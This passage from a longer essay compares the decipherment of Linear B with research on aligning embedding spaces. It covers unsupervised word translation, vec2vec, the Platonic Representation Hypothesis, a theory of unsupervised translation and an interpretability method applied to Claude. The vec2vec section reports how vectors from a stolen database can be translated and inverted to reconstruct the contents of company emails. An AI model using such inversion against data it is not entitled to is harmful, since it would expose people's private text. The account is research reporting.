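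This gave a rough match, which was best for common words. To refine it, they collected pairs of common words that were each other's nearest neighbours after the rotation, and treated these pairs as a small dictionary. If X holds the vectors of the first language's words and Y the vectors of their partners, the best rotation is the W that makes this as small as possible:

‖WX − Y‖

The solution is W = UVᵀ, where U and V come from factoring the matrix YXᵀ by singular value decomposition. The method also corrects for words that lie close to many others and so turn up as false translations.

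Without a dictionary, Conneau and colleagues also needed another way to know when to stop training. They measured the average similarity between the 10,000 most common words and their supposed translations, and found that it rose and fell with the true accuracy.

Only then did they use a real dictionary, to check the translations of 1,500 words. The table gives the percentage for which the first choice among 200,000 candidates was correct. For comparison, it also gives the result when they found the rotation from a dictionary of 5,000 words:

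| From English to | Without a dictionary | With a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7 | 81.4 |
| French | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| German | 74.0 | 73.5 |
| Russian | 44.0 | 51.7 |
| Chinese | 32.5 | 42.7 |
| Esperanto | 28.2 | 29.3 |

Using a bilingual dictionary brought no meaningful improvement for Spanish, French and German. Even for Chinese, a method that used only information about which words appear near each other in each language translated a third of the words correctly.

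### Languages with different shapes

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried the same method on languages that Conneau and colleagues had left out. They compared it with a simpler method that starts from words spelt identically in both languages, many of them proper names, and finds the rotation from those:

| Languages | Shape alone (%) | Starting from identical words (%) |
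|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| English to Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| English to Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| English to Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| English to Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| Estonian to Finnish | 29.6 | 24.4 |

Finnish and Estonian nouns have more than ten cases, so one English noun corresponds to many forms, and Søgaard and colleagues suspect that this changes the shape too much. Using a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words gave no better results. Most runs for Greek, Finnish and Estonian failed, but about one in ten did as well as Turkish, which scored 33 per cent.

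The method could also fail on an easy pair of languages. English and Spanish matched well when both sets of vectors came from the same sort of text, but accuracy was close to zero when, for example, one came from parliamentary proceedings and the other from medical documents. It was also zero when different algorithms produced the two sets. The early successes depended on Wikipedia covering much the same subjects in every language. Vectors trained on palace records of sheep and chariot wheels would probably not have matched vectors trained on Homer.

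The identical words helped match Greek, much as the place names Knossos and Amnisos helped Ventris decipher Linear B. A few names shared by both languages determine the rotation, which then matches the rest of the vocabulary.

Søgaard and colleagues also devised a measure of how similar two vocabularies are in shape, based on which words are neighbours. It predicted the method's success well, with a correlation of 0.89. But they needed a dictionary to calculate it, so someone without one could not use it to tell in advance whether the method would fail.

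### From one model's vectors to another's

The same idea can be applied to two neural networks. An embedding model turns a passage of text into one vector, so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. Two such models usually give the same passage unrelated vectors. Someone who steals a database of vectors without the model that made them therefore faces a problem like that of reading a text in an unknown script.

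Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated one model's vectors into another's without having both vectors for any passage. They assumed only that the hidden texts were in English and that they could run the second model on any text. Their program, vec2vec, uses the same kind of contest as the word-translation method, but adds constraints. For example, a vector translated into the other model's space and back must return to where it started, and the vectors of two passages must be as similar after translation as before. Removing either of these constraints reduced accuracy to zero.

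Each translator was trained on a million passages per model, with no passage shared between the two models, and tested on new ones. Given a translated vector, the program picked the right passage out of 8,192 between 82 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models.

Some of these results are less impressive than they look, because three of the five models were derived from the same earlier network, BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly before any translation. Between models of different origin, untranslated vectors matched no better than chance, but vec2vec still reached at least 82 per cent.

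Performance dropped as the material became less familiar. On medical records, translations between models of different origin were correct for 1 to 60 per cent of passages. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, the figure ranged from 0 to 72 per cent.

The amount of text also mattered. In one pair of models, 10,000 vectors from the unknown model gave 1 per cent, 50,000 gave 81 per cent and a million gave 92 per cent. Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. A reader without paired texts would need some way to recognise the best attempt, such as the average that Conneau and colleagues used.

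Jha and colleagues then fed translated vectors from 50 company emails to an existing program that reconstructs text. For the best pairs of models, a language model judged that the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80 per cent of the emails. For instance, an email announcing that an expense report was ready for approval was reconstructed as a sentence about an upcoming expense statement.

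A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), attempts the same task with linear transformations, which are closer to the rotation used for words.

All the passages were in English and most of the models had learnt from similar text, so the task was closer to matching two scripts for one language than to matching two languages. The readable model served the same purpose as the Cypriot syllabary did for Linear B, but it resembled the unreadable model much more closely than the syllabary resembled Linear B.

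### Whether models converge

Jha and colleagues based their work on a conjecture from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) that neural networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on one shared statistical model of the world as they get larger. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

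Huh and colleagues measured how similar two models are by comparing nearest neighbours. For each picture in a collection, they listed the pictures that each model placed closest to it and counted how many appeared on both lists. If three out of ten did, the score was 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks resembled each other more.

Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours for a caption matched the vision models' nearest neighbours for the picture. They suggest that each new task rules out some representations, so few remain for a model with many tasks. They accept that the match between models has limits, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

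This comparison requires knowing which caption belongs to which picture. It can show that two models have similar shapes, but not that anyone could match them without that knowledge.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that two features of large models inflate such scores. Larger models use longer vectors, which make unrelated sets of vectors look more alike on many measures unless the number of examples grows too. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 48 layers give 2,304.

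To correct for both, they shuffled the pairs so that each picture went with the wrong caption, and repeated the comparison many times. They counted only the part of each score above what shuffled pairs typically reached. After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that use all the distances. The agreement about nearest neighbours remained, but the distances between those neighbours did not agree.

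A rotation leaves distances unchanged, so it can match two sets of points by shape only if their distances already agree. If a vision model and a language model agree only on which items are neighbours, a rotation may place a picture in roughly the right area but not on the right caption. The results of Jha and colleagues suggest that text models agree with each other more closely than that.

Later papers dispute what the models share. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between a model's ability and its similarity to others appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons set the order of near neighbours against distances across the whole space, so a difference in results could come from either the scale or the use of distances. The paper therefore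 adds a measure of the whole shape that ignores distances. Its subtitle is "Structure over Geometry".

Other objections are philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends a shared structure of meaning but calls the Platonic version unmotivated, because the statistics of the world are not a representation that models could converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, and that some of the agreement may be coincidence.

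When an investigator matches two models, the reason they are similar matters much more than whether they are converging on reality. If they are similar because they learnt from the same human writing, matching will work best on subjects people have already written about and, judging by the medical records, will weaken quickly on other subjects.

### When translation without paired texts is possible

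*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) examines when translation without paired examples can succeed. The researchers had sperm whales in mind, whose calls have no parallel text and probably share little structure with human language.

In this framework, the investigator has a set of candidate translators and a way to rate how plausible an English text is, such as a language model. GPT-3 assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" a probability more than 1,000 times that of the same sentence with "father". The investigator translates the unknown texts with every candidate and keeps the one whose translations are most plausible overall.

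One of the paper's two simplified languages consists only of facts such as "sharks eat salmon". The paper illustrates it with three Welsh sentences, *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*, and four English ones. *Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, and the only English sentence that repeats an animal is "sharks eat sharks", so *siarc* is "shark". *Eog* appears beside *siarc*, so it is "salmon", and *bennog* is "herring".

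For languages of this kind, they proved that with 99 per cent probability the share of mistranslated sentences is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of things we have facts about in English, and r is the number mentioned in the unknown language. The average number of facts per thing is d, and m is the number of sentences in the unknown language. The agreement between the two sets of facts is α, which runs from 0 to 1.

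Quadrupling the number of sentences halves the second term, but the first doesn't depend on m, so more text never shrinks it. If two fish eat the same things and the same things eat them, you can't tell them apart however many sentences you have. Only more facts about each fish, or better agreement between the two languages, can help. If the agreement halves, you need four times as many facts to keep the first term the same.

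Their other model assumes no structure in the unknown language. The two languages share only what neither contains, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". The error is then at most a constant times

ln |Θ| / (α × the smaller of m and |T|)

In this formula |Θ| is the number of candidate translators, |T| is the number of different texts in the unknown language, and α is the share of all possible texts that both languages exclude. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some sets of translators no method can do much better.

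The formula gives a rough estimate of how much the grid helped Ventris. If 75 signs stand for 75 known syllables, there are 75! ways to assign them, a number whose natural logarithm is about 252. A complete grid leaves 157 trillion ways, with a logarithm of about 33. By this measure, the grid cut the text he needed to about an eighth. Linear B fits the model only loosely, but the grid did reduce the amount of text he needed.

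The theorems assume that the correct translator is among the candidates and that the plausibility ratings do not exclude the correct translations. A real reader could not check either assumption. The proofs also ignore how long it would take to search the candidates. The researchers tested their results only on artificial languages, and the first kind had no more than ten things to talk about.

Goldwasser and colleagues also worry that two beings could talk through a wrong translator and both find the conversation natural. A plausible translation may therefore still be wrong, just as the fluency of Gordon's translation proved nothing, so a reader needs a test other than plausibility.

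### Changing a representation and watching the effect

Someone studying a neural network usually has advantages that Ventris lacked. The Linear B tablets were a fixed and fairly small collection, whereas a network will process as much text as anyone gives it. The investigator also chooses each input and sees each output, so every vector inside the network is paired with a readable text. These pairs are a kind of bilingual text, but a coarse one, because they don't show which part of a vector corresponds to which property of the text. Matching by shape is most useful where even these pairs are missing, as with the stolen database.

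The investigator can also change a representation and run the network again, an experiment Ventris could not perform on the tablets. If a direction in a network encodes the plural, adding it to a representation should change the following verb from *is* to *are*, including in sentences the investigator has not yet examined. This tests the reading as the tripod tablet tested Ventris's, because the result can contradict the reading and was not used to arrive at it. The test is much weaker if the investigator adjusts the strength of the change until each sentence comes out right.

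Despite these advantages, a network may use distinctions that no human language has a word for, whereas the Linear B clerks were people who counted familiar things like sheep and wheels. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss the same problem in sperm whales, which navigate by sonar. Even an ideal translator, they say, might have to render some calls as "something about echolocation". They add that a better description may be possible, since some people blind from birth understand verbs of seeing as accurately as sighted people do.

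### Words that a model could produce

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method for reading a model's representations through the model's own vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the method, and *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes it for general readers.

The last layer of a language model already has a key, the word vectors that the model uses to choose its next word. Earlier layers have no such key. The researchers calculated how small changes to an earlier layer would affect the final vectors at that point in the text and all later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts, which removed those specific to any one text and gave a matrix J for each layer. Multiplying an earlier vector by J and then by the word vectors gives a score for every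 word. The highest-scoring words are those that the vector tends to make the model produce, now or later.

When the model Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five while introspecting deeply, it wrote only the count. Inside the model, the method picked out the words *halfway* and *done*, which were in neither the request nor the answer, as well as *thoughts* and *consciousness*.

Like any plausible reading, lists like these could be wrong, so the researchers tested a prediction of their account. If the model's reasoning passes through representations of what it might later put into words, then training it to give different explanations should change its behaviour, even when nobody asks for an explanation. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever it was interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted situations, where they had not trained it.

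The method then showed *ethical*, *honest* and *integrity* in the model's representations in those situations. When the researchers removed these representations, most of the improvement disappeared. This is strong support, because if training on ethical statements had improved behaviour by some other route, removing them should have made little difference. But the prediction was much less specific than the spelling of a Greek word, since "better behaviour" covers many outcomes. The researchers were also testing their own method on their own company's model.

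The method also cannot read most of the model's features. In its basic form it finds only concepts that the model can express in a single token, and in roughly the first third of the layers its results are mostly noise. When the researchers suppressed the part that the method can read, the model could still write fluently, make sense of its input and draw many simple inferences, although it struggled with more complex reasoning.

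People can describe some of this unread processing in ordinary words. Other researchers have found representations of a word's part of speech and of a line's length in characters, though the model may never put these into words. Nobody knows how much of the rest has a human name. A method that scores human words will always return some words, even if none fits. An investigator can still study a representation that has no name by recording what activates it and predicting how removing it will change the output.
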